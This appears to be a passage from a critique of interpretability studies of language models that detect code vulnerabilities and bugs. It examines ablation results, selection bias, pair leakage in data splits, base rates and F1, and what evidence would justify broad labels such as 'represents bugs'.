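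The ablation results are also hard to reconcile with the claim. If a head signals that code is safe, and its inactivity makes the model answer "vulnerable", then disabling it should make the model call more code vulnerable. But when Al Atiiq and colleagues disabled one of the five heads (head 2 in layer 0), accuracy on vulnerable functions fell to 61.5%, while accuracy on safe ones stayed at 95.1%. The model mostly moved towards answering "safe", the opposite of the expected effect.

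Selection also affects their most striking result, a fall in vulnerability detection from 100% to 6% after removing layer 11. The baseline is 100% because the test kept only functions that the model had classified correctly. The reported accuracies imply that about 27% of these functions were vulnerable. If the subset included every correct answer, the model had recognised at most 88 of the 236 vulnerable functions, or 37%. A circuit that explains those answers would therefore cover only a minority of the vulnerable functions.

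They also removed the 20 neurons in layer 7 that differed most between the groups, which halved accuracy on vulnerable functions. They don't report removing 20 other neurons as a control, so it is unclear how much of the loss is specific to these neurons. To check whether function length affects the results, they could repeat the analysis on pairs of vulnerable and safe functions with nearly equal token counts, or on functions and their repaired versions.

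### Pairs of Java functions

Melo and colleagues used such pairs, which removes most of the difference in length. Their best F1, 0.89 on the GitHub bugs, is very unlikely to be due to luck, even after a search over all layers and many numbers of latents. Guessing on 36 balanced test functions would give 32 or more right answers only about once in a million attempts.

The training set was a random 80% of the functions, and the paper doesn't say whether both versions of a function stayed together. If the split ignored pairs, about 80% of the test functions had their other version in the training set. This might have lowered the score. Near-copies in the training and test sets usually inflate a score, but here the two versions have opposite labels, so a classifier that memorised the training functions would tend to give the wrong answer on their counterparts. Keeping pairs together would make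 the score easier to interpret, and would also allow a simpler test in which the classifier has to pick the buggy version from each pair.

The more serious question is how well a classifier could do with words alone. The paper describes a baseline that uses TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to rare words, but shows its results only in a chart and does not discuss them separately. It reports that classifiers using Gemma's latents beat all the baselines on each collection. A fair comparison would tune the TF-IDF classifier with the same search over settings used for the latents.

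Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect superficial patterns such as token statistics. Much of their analysis of which latents matter uses layer 0, where a few latents account for most of the predictive weight for Gemma. They take this to mean that early layers already encode the meaning of code, but it could equally mean that a few tokens tend to differ between buggy and repaired functions.

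They also measure how well a classifier trained on one collection works on another, using the relative change in F1:

$$\Delta = \frac{F_1(\text{new collection}) - F_1(\text{original collection})}{F_1(\text{original collection})}$$

A small change in F1 between collections (Δ) is evidence of general knowledge only if the original F1 was well above that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. A classifier that calls every function buggy has the same F1 on every balanced collection, so its Δ is exactly zero, which counts as good transfer.

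A balanced collection also makes a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a classifier catches 89% of faulty functions and wrongly flags 11% of sound ones. On balanced data, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.89. If only 5% of functions are faulty, then among 1,000 functions it flags about 45 of the 50 faulty ones and 105 of the 950 sound ones:

| Share of functions that are faulty | Precision | Recall | F1 |
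| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Both rows use the same classifier. On MBPP, a high base rate made a latent that flagged nearly everything look accurate, while the lower base rate here makes a much better detector look poor. An F1 score for a bug latent is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

### How broad a label the evidence supports

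Even after corrections for base rates and selection, a label can be broader than the evidence supports. "Fires on undefined names in Python sessions" and "represents bugs" might both fit the same latent's strongest examples, but they imply very different predictions about programs on which the latent hasn't been tested.

| Label | What a researcher would need to show |
| --- | --- |
| "Fires on undefined names in Python sessions" | Higher activation on an undefined name than on an equally surprising defined one in the same session, and few firings on other text |
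| "Fires on undefined names" | The same result in files as well as sessions, and in several languages |
| "Fires on faulty code" | The same result for many kinds of fault, including programs that run normally but return the wrong answer, with small effects from comments, names and length |
| "Represents bugs" | All of this, and evidence that the model uses the latent's normal activation when it judges or repairs code |

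Saying that a latent "represents" a bug suggests that later layers use its activation as information about the bug. Clamping the latent far outside its normal range doesn't show this. A more direct test would replace the latent's activation on a faulty program with its value on the repaired version and check whether the model's judgement changes.

A broader label also needs a different kind of sample. Five hundred programs with undefined names are a large sample for the narrow label but only one example for a claim about bugs in general, because they all contain the same kind of fault. The sample size for the general claim is the number of kinds of fault tested. Suppose a researcher draws five kinds at random from a long list, and the latent detects all five. A latent that detects only 55% of the kinds on the list would still detect all five about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.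 Five successes out of five therefore rule out, at the usual 5% level, only latents that detect fewer than about 55% of the kinds. Twenty out of twenty would raise that threshold to about 86%, and raising it to 95% would take 59 out of 59.

Researchers rarely sample kinds of fault at random. They tend to choose familiar ones that are easy to plant, such as division by zero, which a model has probably seen more often than most. Twenty successes on such faults would support a label that lists those faults, but the 86% figure would not apply to bugs in general.
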